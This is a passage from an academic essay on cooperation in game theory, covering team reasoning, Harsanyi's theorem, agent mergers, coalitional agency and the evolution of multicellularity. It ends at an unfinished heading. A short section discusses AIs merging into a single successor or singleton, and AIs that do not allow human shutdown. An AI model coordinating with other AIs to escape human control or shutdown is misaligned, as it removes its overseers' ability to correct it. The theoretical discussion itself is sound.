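Noichl and Marx (2023), in *Simulation of Group Agency*, follow Bacharach in modelling the team as an extra player, a coordinator who picks a combination of moves and gives each member a part. The coordinator is fictional, unlike the friend who decides for Bill and Rose when they hand over their caps. Each team reasoner works out the instructions herself and could still ignore them.

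### Why caring about the other player may not be enough

It is tempting to think that a team reasoner is just someone who cares about the other player. The following dilemma shows the difference. Its payoffs are 5 for a lone defector, 4 each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
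| First player defects | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose both players come to care equally about the two payoffs, so that each wants the total to be as high as possible:

| | Total in the first payoff table | Total in the second payoff table |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 8 |
| Only one cooperates | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 6 |

This makes cooperating the better move in the first table whatever the other player does. In the second table, a player should cooperate if the other cooperates (8 against 5) but defect if the other defects (6 against 5). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, so two perfectly benevolent players face a version of Hi-Lo, in which they want the same thing but each still has to guess what the other will do.

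This happens whenever mutual defection gives a higher total than cooperation by only one player. Schinner (2024), in *The Rationality of Team Reasoning*, gives another dilemma where it doesn't happen, with payoffs of 10, 7, 2 and 0 in the same order. Stronger altruism would also produce cooperation in the second table, where a player who gave her own payoff less than 40 per cent of the weight, and the other player's the rest, would cooperate whatever he did. But no amount of altruism helps in Hi-Lo, because the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell and so no weighting changes the game.

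Voting is a more practical example, which Schinner takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Going to the polling station takes a voter time, and her vote almost certainly won't change the result. If it makes no difference, casting it helps nobody, however much she cares about her fellow supporters. But she can still ask what they should all do together, and then do her part.

Sugden has a different objection to explaining cooperation by unselfish preferences. *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (Sugden, 2014) describes a game in which the first player can leave things as they are, so that both get 0, or send money to the second. If she sends it, the second player can return a share, which gives each of them 2, or keep everything, which gives him 5 and her −1. In the economist Matthew Rabin's theory, people like to repay kindness, and an act is kind only if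 the person gives something up to benefit someone else. If the first player is sure that the second will return a share, she expects to get 2 instead of 0 by sending the money, so she gives nothing up and her act isn't kind. He then has no kindness to repay, so he keeps everything. The theory therefore can't explain how she could be rightly certain that he will return a share.

Sugden avoids this result by treating "send and return" as something the two players do together. She sends the money as her part, and he completes it by returning a share. He is responding to her intention that both should benefit, so it doesn't matter that she benefits too.

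Binmore's objection to one-shot cooperation is that payoffs should include everything that influences a player's choice, so a player who rationally cooperates must have been playing some other game. Gold (2014) replies in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* that this argument assumes only individuals can be agents. On her reading, the payoffs show what each player wants to achieve if she thinks of herself as an individual agent, and a player who thinks that way should defect. If she thinks of the pair as the agent, she may want to achieve something different as one of its members. Her payoffs then change, but only because she has changed her view of who is deciding. Rabin's theory, by contrast, changes the payoffs but still treats the two players as separate deciders.

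### When the other player may not think as a team

A team reasoner often can't be sure that the other player is one too. Bacharach used ω (omega) for the probability that any given player sees the game as a problem "for us". Anyone who doesn't will ask "What should I do?" and defect. A team reasoner therefore looks for the best plan for players like her to follow, allowing for the chance that the other player won't follow it.

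Take the second payoff table, and suppose the team values the total. Under the plan "cooperate", both players cooperate with probability ω², exactly one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². The expected total is

8ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω².

Under the plan "defect", both players defect whether or not they reason as a team, and the total is always 6. "Cooperate" is better when 4ω² > 2ω, which means ω > 1/2. If the team told only one player to cooperate, the expected total would be 6 − ω, which is never better than 6.

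The first table has no such threshold. A lone cooperator raises the total from 2 to 5, so the team does better if she cooperates. Gold and Colman note that she should do so even if she is certain that the other player will defect and leave her with nothing.

The same model shows how planning as a team can differ from benevolence. In the second table, suppose each player has a 40 per cent chance of being benevolent and otherwise defects. If a benevolent player expects any other benevolent player to cooperate, she expects a total of 6.2 if she cooperates and 5.6 if she defects, so cooperation by benevolent players is an equilibrium. But the expected total when they all cooperate is only 5.84, and it would be 6 if they all defected. None of them can find this improvement by considering a change to her own move alone. Team reasoners would find it, because they compare whole plans. Gold reports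 Bacharach's general proof that the best team plan is always an equilibrium among benevolent individuals, though they can also have equilibria that are not the best plan.

A plan that is good for the pair can still be bad for the person who carries it out. If ω is 0.6, the plan "cooperate" gives the pair an expected total of 6.24, compared with 6 if both defect. But a player who knows that she is a team reasoner expects only 2.4 for herself, while an individual reasoner in her place would expect 4.2. She would get 3 if both players defected, and she can expect at least that much from cooperating only if ω is 3/4 or more.

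Bacharach accepted this kind of sacrifice. He thought that identification with a group could explain why some members of nationalist movements are willing to die for the cause. He also left open what a team tries to maximise, and used the total, or the average, only as an example. Karpus and Gold show how harsh that measure can be. They start with an ordinary dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets 0. They then raise the first player's payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 5. The total is now highest, at 5, when the first player defects and the second cooperates. To maximise it, the second player must accept 0, though he could have guaranteed himself at least 1 by defecting.

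### Two views of how people join a team

Bacharach thought that people come to identify with a group without choosing to, much as someone looking at the well-known picture of a goblet may suddenly see two faces instead. He called the set of concepts a person uses to think about her situation a frame, and someone whose frame includes "we" may start to reason as a team member. He expected this to be more likely when an equilibrium of the game is worse for everyone than some other outcome, as in both Hi-Lo and the dilemma. Other triggers include belonging to the same social category, facing a common fate or meeting face to face. In the dilemma, however, a player may notice that the other could double-cross her, which makes her less likely to think of the two of them as "we".

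Because people have no control over this process, Bacharach can use it to explain what players believe about each other. He suggested that someone who comes to see a game as a problem "for us" also gets some sense of how likely other people are to see it that way. This resembles the reasoning of the twins, who treat their own choices as evidence of each other's, but a causal theorist can accept it more easily because players don't choose their frame to get good news about someone else's.

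Bacharach suggested that natural selection had favoured this disposition because it helped some groups do better than others. Sugden doubts that explanation, and Amadae and Lempert show in *The long-term viability of team reasoning* (2015) that it may not be needed. In their model, randomly paired players play single rounds of either Hi-Lo or the Prisoner's Dilemma. Team reasoners always choose high in Hi-Lo and cooperate in the dilemma, while individual reasoners choose high only some of the time and always defect.

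In one of their examples, cooperating in the dilemma lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In Hi-Lo, each player gets 1 if both choose high, 0 if both choose low and −1 if they differ. Individual reasoners choose high half the time. A population of team reasoners can resist a few individual reasoners if more than half of the games are Hi-Lo. If Hi-Lo makes up less than 80 per cent of the games, a population of individual reasoners can also resist a few team reasoners. Between 50 and 80 per cent, which type takes over depends on the starting mix.

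The result depends heavily on how badly individual reasoners play Hi-Lo. If they learned by some other means to choose high 96 per cent of the time, team reasoners would be safe from them only if Hi-Lo made up about 93 per cent of the games. Noichl and Marx simulated 100 agents on a grid and found that team reasoning could survive if coordination games were common enough, but its survival also depended on how many other kinds of reasoner there were and how capable they were.

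Sugden thinks team reasoning should not require any sacrifice. He distinguishes the collective interest of a team, considered as a single entity, from the common interests of its members. In his view, people who cooperate for mutual benefit intend each of them to gain. He measures each player's gain relative to the highest payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In the second payoff table that payoff is 3, which she can secure by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives both players 4, so it counts as mutually beneficial. An outcome in which only one player cooperates does not count as mutually beneficial, whatever the total payoff.

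With more than two players, Sugden adds a second condition. Suppose three drivers are stuck in the same snowdrift. Digging a way out adds 4 to each driver's payoff, but the work subtracts a total of 6, split equally among those who dig. If two dig and the third waits, their payoffs are 1, 1 and 4. All three do better than the 0 that each could guarantee by waiting, but the third driver has contributed nothing to the other two. To exclude such cases, Sugden requires that any subgroup who do their part gain something from the participation of the rest. If all three dig, each gets 2 and the arrangement meets both conditions.

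Sugden also thinks that a player should do her part only if she has assurance, meaning reason to believe that the others will do theirs and that they endorse the same way of reasoning. He compares this to a contract that takes effect only when both parties have signed. The first to sign has made a commitment, but doesn't have to do anything until the second signs. Unlike Bacharach, he thinks that people can choose whether to endorse team reasoning, although he doesn't think that rationality requires them to endorse it.

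This protects team reasoners from exploitation, but it means that Sugden's theory no longer picks out high as the only answer to Hi-Lo, the puzzle that best supports team reasoning. Each player in Hi-Lo can guarantee only 0, so "both choose low" is also mutually beneficial by Sugden's definition. Two players who expect each other to choose low could therefore keep doing so as good members of a team. Sugden accepts this because he has in mind practices such as the informal rules about who gives way on the road. Drivers cooperate by following these rules, though nobody could work them out by pure reasoning and better ones may exist. Gold and Colman leave this version out of their discussion because it doesn't single out high.

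It is also unclear where the assurance would come from in a single meeting between strangers. Gold mentions public acts of commitment and repeated experience of how people in a population behave. Strangers may share such experience, but they may not. The philosopher Abraham Roth finds a more general problem in *Team reasoning and shared intention* (2014). He argues that if team reasoning is different from individual reasoning, a team reasoner must be able to believe rationally that others reason as she does, without having reached that belief from evidence in the usual way. Defenders of team reasoning would then have to explain what makes the belief rational.

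### Can it be rational to start?

Hurley argued that if a player can decide whether to think as an individual or as a team member, she can make that decision rationally. If she sees, as an individual, that a group she belongs to could achieve outcomes she prefers to anything she could achieve alone, she should choose to act as part of that group.

But this advice doesn't work in the Prisoner's Dilemma if she judges it by her own payoffs. She can choose whether she identifies with the pair, but not whether the other player does. With the second payoff table, if he identifies and cooperates, she gets 4 by doing the same and 5 by remaining an individual. If he doesn't, she gets 0 by identifying and 3 by remaining an individual. Choosing whether to identify is therefore another Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs. Karpus and Gold similarly object that anyone who puts individual goals first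 has to explain why a player shouldn't double-cross a partner who reasons as a team member. She would have a reason to identify if he could see her choice and respond to it, but that would be the kind of mutual inspection that program games require.

Hurley also suggested judging the options by goals that don't belong to any particular agent, such as the general good. People would work out which of the units of agency open to them would best serve that goal. This avoids favouring the individual, but a player who doesn't already care about the general good still needs a reason to adopt it as a goal. Gold and Colman trace that problem back to Plato's *Republic* and think it still has no satisfactory solution.

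Gold and Colman conclude that the obstacles probably can't be overcome. Instrumental rationality, the kind that game theory studies, means choosing good means to given ends, and those ends have to be somebody's. Whether the player evaluates the options as an individual or as a member of the team, she has already adopted one of the two points of view she is supposed to be choosing between. They quote the economist Nicholas Bardsley, who observes that even someone wondering whether to ask "what am I to do?" or "what are we to do?" has already taken a first-person singular point of view.

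But the same objection applies to anyone who claims that rationality requires a player to think as an individual. An essay in the New Statesman (2020) argues that although we all benefit individually from some kinds of team thinking, it doesn't follow that individual rationality is more basic. Gold and Colman add that standard theory doesn't always favour whoever makes the choice, since strictly speaking that is a person at one moment, and most people think her interests over a lifetime matter more. If they are right, neither a defector nor a team reasoner can show that the other has made a mistake in reasoning.

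The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that rationality itself favours cooperation. He argued that rational players should aim for an outcome that is efficient and divides the gains fairly, because a society founded on mutual benefit could accept that principle. Karpus and Gold note that he admitted he had not yet connected this principle to rational choice.

The remaining arguments are moral. Donald Regan proposed a form of utilitarianism in which each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, to produce the best results possible given what the non-cooperators do. This rule determines both which team to join and how to respond to people who won't join. Suppose a follower of Regan's theory cares about the total payoff and meets a known defector. With the second table she should defect, because cooperating alone would reduce the total from 6 to 5. With the first table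 she should cooperate, even though she gets nothing. That may be admirable, but the argument will persuade only someone who already accepts Regan's moral aim.

Anderson instead starts from identity, arguing that the principle it is rational to act on depends on who one takes oneself to be. A person who sees herself as a member of a group therefore has reason to do her part in what its members jointly will. People belong to many groups whose demands conflict, and Anderson thinks morality requires them to identify with a community that includes everyone. She concedes she can't show that rationality requires it.

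Schinner finds two gaps in this proposal. Anderson doesn't explain why a person's identity as a member of humanity should take priority over their other identities. She also says too little about the independent individual who supposedly has all these identities, and whose own interests favor defection. Schinner thinks that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, whose idea of practical identity Anderson builds on, can fill the first gap, but only by giving up team reasoning.

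## Merging: several agents become one

Team reasoners imagine a coordinator, but an imaginary coordinator can't stop any of them from defecting. Players who merge hand their choices to a single real agent, as Bill and Rose did with their friend. Even selfish players can have good reason to merge, but they must agree on what the new agent should aim for and make sure that neither backs out later.

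### Building a joint successor

Wei Dai made the case for merging a year before proposing updateless decision theory. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two corporations that can either trade or merge. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, the continuing expense of getting managers and employees to act in the owners' interests.

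Two AIs might avoid both kinds of cost by building a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and assets to it. (A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it.) They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it, and Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. If the argument is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals.

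Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals. A group of them could agree that each will maximise the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party to enforce the agreement. This process might stop when two groups are left, because nobody would remain to act as the third party.

Dai expected shared goals to work as well as merging, but agents that share goals still choose separately. Like the two benevolent players in the discussion of team reasoning, agents that have rewritten themselves to maximise the same total can still get stuck in mutual defection, whereas a single successor would pick the better outcome.

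Some AIs may be unable to merge. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* gives the example of an AI that allows humans to shut it down or change how it works. Such an AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't allow this, because their successor would have to both accept and not accept human control.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Dai's weighted average comes from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose two founders and their successor all judge risky options by expected utility, and the founders agree about how likely each outcome would be under each policy the successor might follow. Suppose also that the successor's policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one founder without being worse for the other. The successor must then be maximising

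*w* × (first founder's utility) + (1 − *w*) × (second founder's utility)

for some fixed weight *w* between 0 and 1.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a geometric proof of a closely related result. Each policy is a point on a graph, with the first founder's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second founder's on the vertical axis. The successor can choose between policies at random, so it can also reach any point on a straight line between two available points. The available points therefore fill a shape with no dents, and the Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

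The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. With the payoffs in the first table, a successor scores mutual cooperation at 3, an outcome where only the first player defects at 5*w*, and the reverse at 5(1 − *w*). Mutual cooperation scores highest if *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If *w* is 0.7, the successor has the first player defect and the second cooperate, for a score of 3.5. The second player would then get 0, but he can get 1 by staying separate, so he would refuse those terms. Merging therefore turns the dilemma into a negotiation over weights, in which stronger founders may demand more.

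### Two agents who want cake

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives an example in which no weights seem satisfactory. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each values every cake equally. They build a successor to divide ten cakes. If each cake adds 0.6 to the successor's score when Alice gets it and 0.4 when Bob does, Alice gets all ten. If the weights favour Bob, he gets all ten. If both weights are 0.5, every division scores 5, so the successor is indifferent, and the slightest incentive could lead it to give all the cake to one of them.

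Dai had already found a similar problem two months after proposing mergers. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagined one AI that wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least the same share turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but both can fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war. A successor that adds the two utilities will pursue whichever goal has the better chance, even if only slightly better. If the founders know in advance which goal that is, the founder with the other goal will refuse to merge. Each would agree only if it got close to an even chance.

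In the cake example, tossing a coin would give Alice and Bob five cakes each on average. But an agent that maximises expected utility can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, because the value of the toss is the average of theirs. The founders can avoid this problem by tossing the coin first and then building a successor that serves only the winner. That successor is an ordinary maximiser, but it doesn't pursue the loser's goal at all.

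Defenders of weighted sums reply that the example depends on the odd assumption that a tenth cake is worth as much as the first. If each founder's utility is instead the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights give them five each, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give them about 6.9 and 3.1. They add that founders who do value every cake equally shouldn't object to getting all or nothing. Suppose a shared fund can buy 12 cakes for whichever founder is cheaper to supply or 10 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Splitting the money equally gives each founder 5.5 cakes on average, while spending it all on whoever is cheaper to supply gives each an average of 6.

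Ngo accepts this as a description of ideal bargaining but thinks the deal fails under more realistic conditions. Founders have a strong incentive to lie, because in general the only way to learn another agent's utilities is to ask. If the successor weights both founders equally, and Bob says a cake is worth 1.1 to him when it is really worth 1, he gets all ten cakes. Alice, expecting this, will say 1.2. Dai's check during construction doesn't help, because it compares the successor with the agreed utility function rather than with what the founders really want. Inspecting the founders' own code might help, but Dai had hoped to avoid that harder task.

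The losing founder also has reason to withdraw. Once Alice learns that Bob is cheaper to supply, she can expect no cake and would be better off leaving. She can't leave if she has handed over everything she owns and shut down, as the AIs do in some versions of Dai's proposal. But companies and countries that pool their decisions usually still have members who can object, sue or secede. Outsiders can interfere too. An ally of Alice's might offer the successor cheap pies that only Alice may eat, which would divert some of Bob's resources to feeding her.

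### Founders who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the founders agree about probabilities, and Dai's second example shows how disagreement can prevent a merger. Two AIs find a locked safe, and it costs $1 to try a combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but they have different ones in mind. If they stay separate, each tries its own and expects 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 from trying either, and leave the safe shut. Both founders can predict this, so they refuse to merge.

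Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that, to be Pareto-optimal in such cases, a successor must use each founder's own beliefs to judge how well an act serves that founder. In Dai's example, the successor could spend a dollar on each combination and give the contents to whichever founder was right, so that each founder again expects 2.7.

A Pareto-optimal successor must also change the founders' weights over time, in proportion to how well each founder's beliefs predicted what it observes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 while Bob thinks it is 0.1. If it rains, Alice's new weight is

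(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and Bob's is 0.1. If it stays dry, their weights are the other way round. The successor in effect settles a bet between them, with influence as the stake. Both are glad to make the bet. Alice expects her weight to average 0.82 after the weather is known (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and Bob expects the same of his. They can't both be right, but neither thinks the arrangement is unfair.

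Critch and Russell show that this betting can improve on any fixed weights. In their example, a robot divides one cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 27. No robot that keeps its weights fixed after seeing the cake can match this for both of them. The bet beats sharing only if they disagree enough. If each were 60 per cent sure, each would expect only 18 from it.

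The weights keep changing as long as the founders' predictions differ. If Alice and Bob each repeat their forecasts for a second day and it rains again, Alice's weight rises to about 0.99. A founder who assigned zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all influence. If Alice wants a library and Bob wants a hospital, a run of wet weather makes the library more likely, even though Alice's better forecasts don't show that her goal is better.

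Such a successor makes every decision, but it doesn't act on a single forecast. Suppose it packs for both founders before a trip, and for each of them an umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is more than one in four. It packs one for Alice, because her forecast is above that threshold, and none for Bob, because his isn't, even though both will be in the same weather. An agent that used the average of their forecasts, 50 per cent, would pack an umbrella for each of them.

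A mathematician could still describe the successor as having consistent beliefs, since it acts as if a coin toss had decided which of two worlds it is in. In one, Alice's beliefs are accurate and only her utility counts, and in the other the same is true of Bob. Rain is then evidence that it is in Alice's world, which is why the formula for the weights looks like the usual rule for updating beliefs on evidence. But neither founder believes in this coin toss, and merging into one decision-maker has not made them agree about beliefs or goals. Critch notes that the shift in weights therefore differs in meaning from learning.

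The result also assumes that each founder knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Someone who expects rain usually becomes less sure after learning that a well-informed partner expects dry weather, and the closer their beliefs get, the less reason they have to bet against each other.

### Coalitions whose members stay distinct

Ngo objects that once a weighted sum exists, nothing protects Alice's and Bob's interests separately. His alternative, coalitional agency, treats an agent as a group of parts that both cooperate and compete, and that may have parts of their own. The parts agree on a lasting procedure for making decisions instead of a fixed goal. Ideally the procedure is incentive-compatible, meaning that each part does best by following it honestly. For example, when two people share a cake and one cuts while the other chooses, the cutter has good reason to cut equal pieces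 and doesn't have to reveal how much she likes cake. A procedure can also cover situations that nobody foresaw when they adopted it.

Ngo sketches a procedure with three components. The parts make predictions by trading in a market, where those who predict well gain influence, much as in Critch's result. They bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward, so no part gains by bidding more than it expects the plan to earn. They settle questions of value by voting. The market's prices would then serve as the coalition's beliefs, and the results of the votes as its goals.

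Ngo favours a voting rule under which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This encourages compromise. Suppose two parts have equal votes, and each values its favourite plan at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 6. If both vote for their favourites, each expects 5. If both switch to the compromise, each gets 6. If only one switches, it expects 3 and the other expects 8. The parts therefore face another Prisoner's Dilemma inside the coalition. If they vote together repeatedly, they could enforce the compromise by retaliating, and with these numbers permanent retaliation works if the chance of another vote is at least 2/3. They would then be cooperating because of repeated play, just as players who had never merged could.

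Ngo calls the theory vague and tentative. It rests on the unproven hypothesis that agents bargaining over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like his markets, auctions and votes. Some critics doubt that the theory needs composite agents, because an ordinary agent could choose to consult others and act as a coalition of them would.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that there is no good mathematics for agents made of other agents. In many existing theories, individuals vote or bargain and produce a contract, which is a different kind of thing from an agent. Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole and its parts are the same kind of object, so that it can describe a conflict between them or a whole that takes power from its parts. For now, Kulveit counts a collective as an agent if treating it as having beliefs and goals helps to predict what it does. A corporation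 usually passes this test, while a crowd in a shopping mall doesn't.

A comment on Kulveit's post suggests a stricter test. Suppose two agents each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both toss, each may be serving its own goal, since tossing is the best choice against an opponent who can guess any definite choice. But no goal for the pair could make two tosses the single best option, because they are worth only the average of the four possible results, and the pair could do at least as well by choosing the best of those results outright. By this test, if Alice and Bob toss separate coins to decide what each does, they have no goal as a pair, even if each is content with the arrangement.

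*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes some progress on when every member gains by joining. It combines the members' probabilities by multiplying them together, after adjusting for each member's weight, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. It proves that, for a group of any size, there are beliefs, interests and weights for which every member is strictly better off. For example, suppose one member gives three outcomes probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, another gives them 10, 40 and 50 per cent, and both care only about the middle one. With equal weights, their combined probability for it is about 47 per cent, up from 40. This is a real gain only if the probabilities describe what the members tend to bring about. Pooling weather forecasts, for example, makes nobody better off by itself.

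Other theorists would let members leave. In *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation*, Zhu and Han (2026) propose that groups merge when this produces a joint gain and split when a member's Shapley value is negative. That value is what a member adds to the group's output, averaged over every order in which members could have joined. Suppose Alice alone produces 4 and Bob alone produces 1, but after a change in circumstances they produce only 2 together. Bob adds 1 if he comes first and takes away 2 if he comes second, so his value is −0.5 and the group splits. Such rules accommodate the wish to withdraw, but a member who can leave is still partly a separate agent, with a reason to keep checking whether it would be better off alone.

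### Merging in living things

Organisms have merged many times without negotiating. Biologists call it an evolutionary transition when entities that used to reproduce independently unite to form a more complex individual. Moreno and Ofria (2021) distinguish fraternal transitions, in which the members are kin, from egalitarian ones, in which they are unrelated. Fraternal transitions produced multicellular bodies from single cells and colonies from individual insects. In one egalitarian transition, free-living cells joined a different kind of cell and evolved into mitochondria, which supply most of a complex cell's energy.

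Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, argue that game theory needs to let players' actions change how many players there are. Their example is *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould made of a single mass of cytoplasm with many nuclei. When it is stretching towards food, an experimenter can cut off its leading few millimetres. The piece can then eat the food without sharing it, or rejoin the mass first. If it rejoins, it is no longer a separate individual, so the payoffs that applied to it alone stop being relevant. The biologist Michael Levin, a co-author, discusses the same example in Nautilus' *The Biologist Blowing Our Minds*, where he reports that the piece rejoined the mass first.

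An ordinary payoff table doesn't handle this well. If the piece eats alone, it gets the meal, but if it rejoins and the whole mass eats, the meal goes to something that wasn't a player when the piece turned back. Still, the behaviour may have a simple cause. The piece and the mass are genetically the same, and fragments that automatically fuse on contact would behave the same way without weighing any options.

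Levin and his co-authors describe cancer as the reverse process. Cells in a healthy tissue are electrically connected and work together on tasks such as maintaining an organ. While connected, a cell can't easily move elsewhere in the body. If the connection breaks, the cell begins to treat the rest of the body as its environment and returns to the older goals of a single-celled organism, feeding and reproducing. It may then disconnect further and become still more independent. On this view, the boundary of the self has shrunk from the organ to the cell.

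### A dilemma with "merge" and "split"

Lakshwin Shreesha, Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Levin simulated these ideas in *Extending Iterated, Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma to Understand Multicellularity* (2025). Chaiken (2025) describes the simulation's rules in *Surveying Michael Levin’s Latent Platonic Spaces*. Players occupy a grid, and the simulation repeatedly picks neighbouring pairs at random to play each other. A player can cooperate, defect, merge or split, and the payoff table covers all four moves. When two players merge, they become a single player that occupies a larger region of the grid and has a memory and a strategy derived from theirs. Splitting undoes the most recent merger, so a player formed by several mergers can only undo them in reverse order.

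A player's fitness is its average payoff. Occasionally, the simulation picks a player that is less fit than all its neighbours and gives it the memory and strategy of the fittest one, so strategies can spread between players that never merge.

When players had memories longer than 1 (the simulations went up to 4), they eventually merged into one. Chaiken also describes this result as convergence to a single cell type, which would be a weaker claim, since many separate cells can be of the same type. Before they merged, the grid formed patterns like those in developing tissue, and long periods of slow change alternated with short bursts of rapid change. Smaller players tended to surround larger ones, like a skin, although the rules didn't require this.

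The model adds merging to a repeated game, so it doesn't show that merging can replace repeated play. The same neighbours can meet many times, strategies respond to remembered moves, and the simulation rewards cooperation over the long run. The dependence on memory suggests that past encounters matter a great deal. The researchers supplied the moves "merge" and "split" and set their payoffs, so the skin is a more surprising result than the merging.

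Anyone building a model of this kind also has to decide how to compare one large player with several small ones. In the first payoff table, two cooperating players get 3 each, or 6 in total. If they merge into one player that gets 3, the average per player stays the same but the total halves. If the merged player gets 6, the average doubles but the total stays the same. Whether merging is beneficial can therefore depend on whether the modeller uses the average or the total. Abramsky and colleagues believe that the mathematics needed to understand systems that add and remove selves as they run doesn't exist yet.

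### Relatives, police and the way back

Many biologists would explain cooperation among a body's cells without supposing that the cells form a new self. A gene can spread by helping copies of itself in other individuals. In the simplest version of this idea, which William Hamilton published in 1964, natural selection favours helping when the recipient's gain multiplied by the relatedness of the two is greater than the helper's loss. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 2, relatedness must be above 1/2. Full siblings, whose relatedness is 1/2, only break even. The cells of a body normally descend from one fertilised egg, so their relatedness is 1 and selection clearly favours helping, even though each cell can still be a separate unit with its own interests.

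*Experimental evolution of multicellularity using microbial pseudo-organisms* notes that although conflict is much lower among genetically identical cells, a mutant cell that cheats can still spread within a body. Starting each generation from a single cell limits the damage, because if the mutation gets into an egg, all the offspring's cells carry it and there are no cooperating cells to exploit.

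Policing also works on players who stay separate. In honeybee colonies, workers eat eggs that other workers have laid. Bodies destroy many cells that grow when they shouldn't. With the payoffs in the first table, a penalty of more than 2 for defecting makes cooperation the better move whatever the other player does. On this view, a tumour is a population of cheating cells that has escaped policing, and the cells' "self" need not have shrunk. Reconnecting a cancerous cell to its neighbours could help distinguish the two explanations. If the cell then behaved normally while its mutations remained, that would be hard to explain by cheating genes alone.

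Even games between pairs of cells can favour life in groups. Gao, Traulsen and Pichugin (2019), in *Interacting cells driving the evolution of multicellular life cycles*, modelled clusters containing two types of cell and looked for the life cycle that made the population grow fastest. Nearly all the two-player games they studied favoured clusters that either broke up into single cells or split into two roughly equal clusters. In *Group-selection via aggregative propagule-formation enables cooperative multicellularity*, cooperative cells persisted despite cheats because they tended to travel to new habitats together, which improved their chance of survival. Neither model relies on the group making choices.

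A group can also become a unit of natural selection without becoming an agent. Hermsen (2022), in *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, simulated altruistic organisms that spontaneously formed colonies. The colonies reproduced by dividing in two, so selection could act on colonies as well as on their members. But nothing in the model made decisions for a colony, and defectors eventually took over every colony.

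How a group forms affects which of these units selection acts on. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compared "snowflake" yeast, whose cells stay attached after dividing, with "floc" yeast, whose separate cells clump together. Each day the researchers selected first for fast growth and then for fast sinking, which favours large groups. The floc yeast improved mainly in how fast its cells grew, while the snowflake yeast improved mainly in how well its groups survived. Groups formed by kin staying together were therefore closer to becoming new individuals than groups formed by separate cells joining.

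Relatedness can't explain why mitochondria cooperate with their hosts, since the two began as unrelated organisms. Mitochondria reproduce along with the cell that contains them, so each does badly if the other dies, and over time they lost most of the genes they would need to live alone. Libby and Ratcliff, in *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity*, describe a similar process in groups of cells. Some traits help a cell inside the group but harm it outside, and each new one makes leaving more harmful. The cells may have joined only because it benefited them as individuals, but eventually they can't survive on their own.

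## Is choosing alike the same as being one agent?

Psychological twins in separate cells always make the same move. One might conclude that they make a single decision in two heads, and that a shared decision procedure is all the unity that matters for action. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives this view its best support. It compares the chooser in Newcomb's problem and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out the same sum. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work properly they must agree. Twins who share a decision procedure are linked in the same way. A causal reasoner thinks she is choosing only the act in her own cell, whereas a functional reasoner thinks she is choosing what the procedure produces wherever it runs, and so sees only one decision to make.

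The other answer is that two agents who choose alike still have separate interests. Each cell of the payoff table lists a payoff for each twin, and a twin who cooperates still wants her own to be as high as possible. The twin in Yudkowsky and Soares's example cooperates because cooperating leaves her "personally better off", with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. It would make no difference to her if a thief later took her twin's winnings.

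As long as neither copy knows what the other has done, a player who shares her copy's interests may well make the same move as a player who cares only about herself. We can tell these two kinds of player apart only if one copy learns something the other doesn't know.

### A copy that has already cooperated

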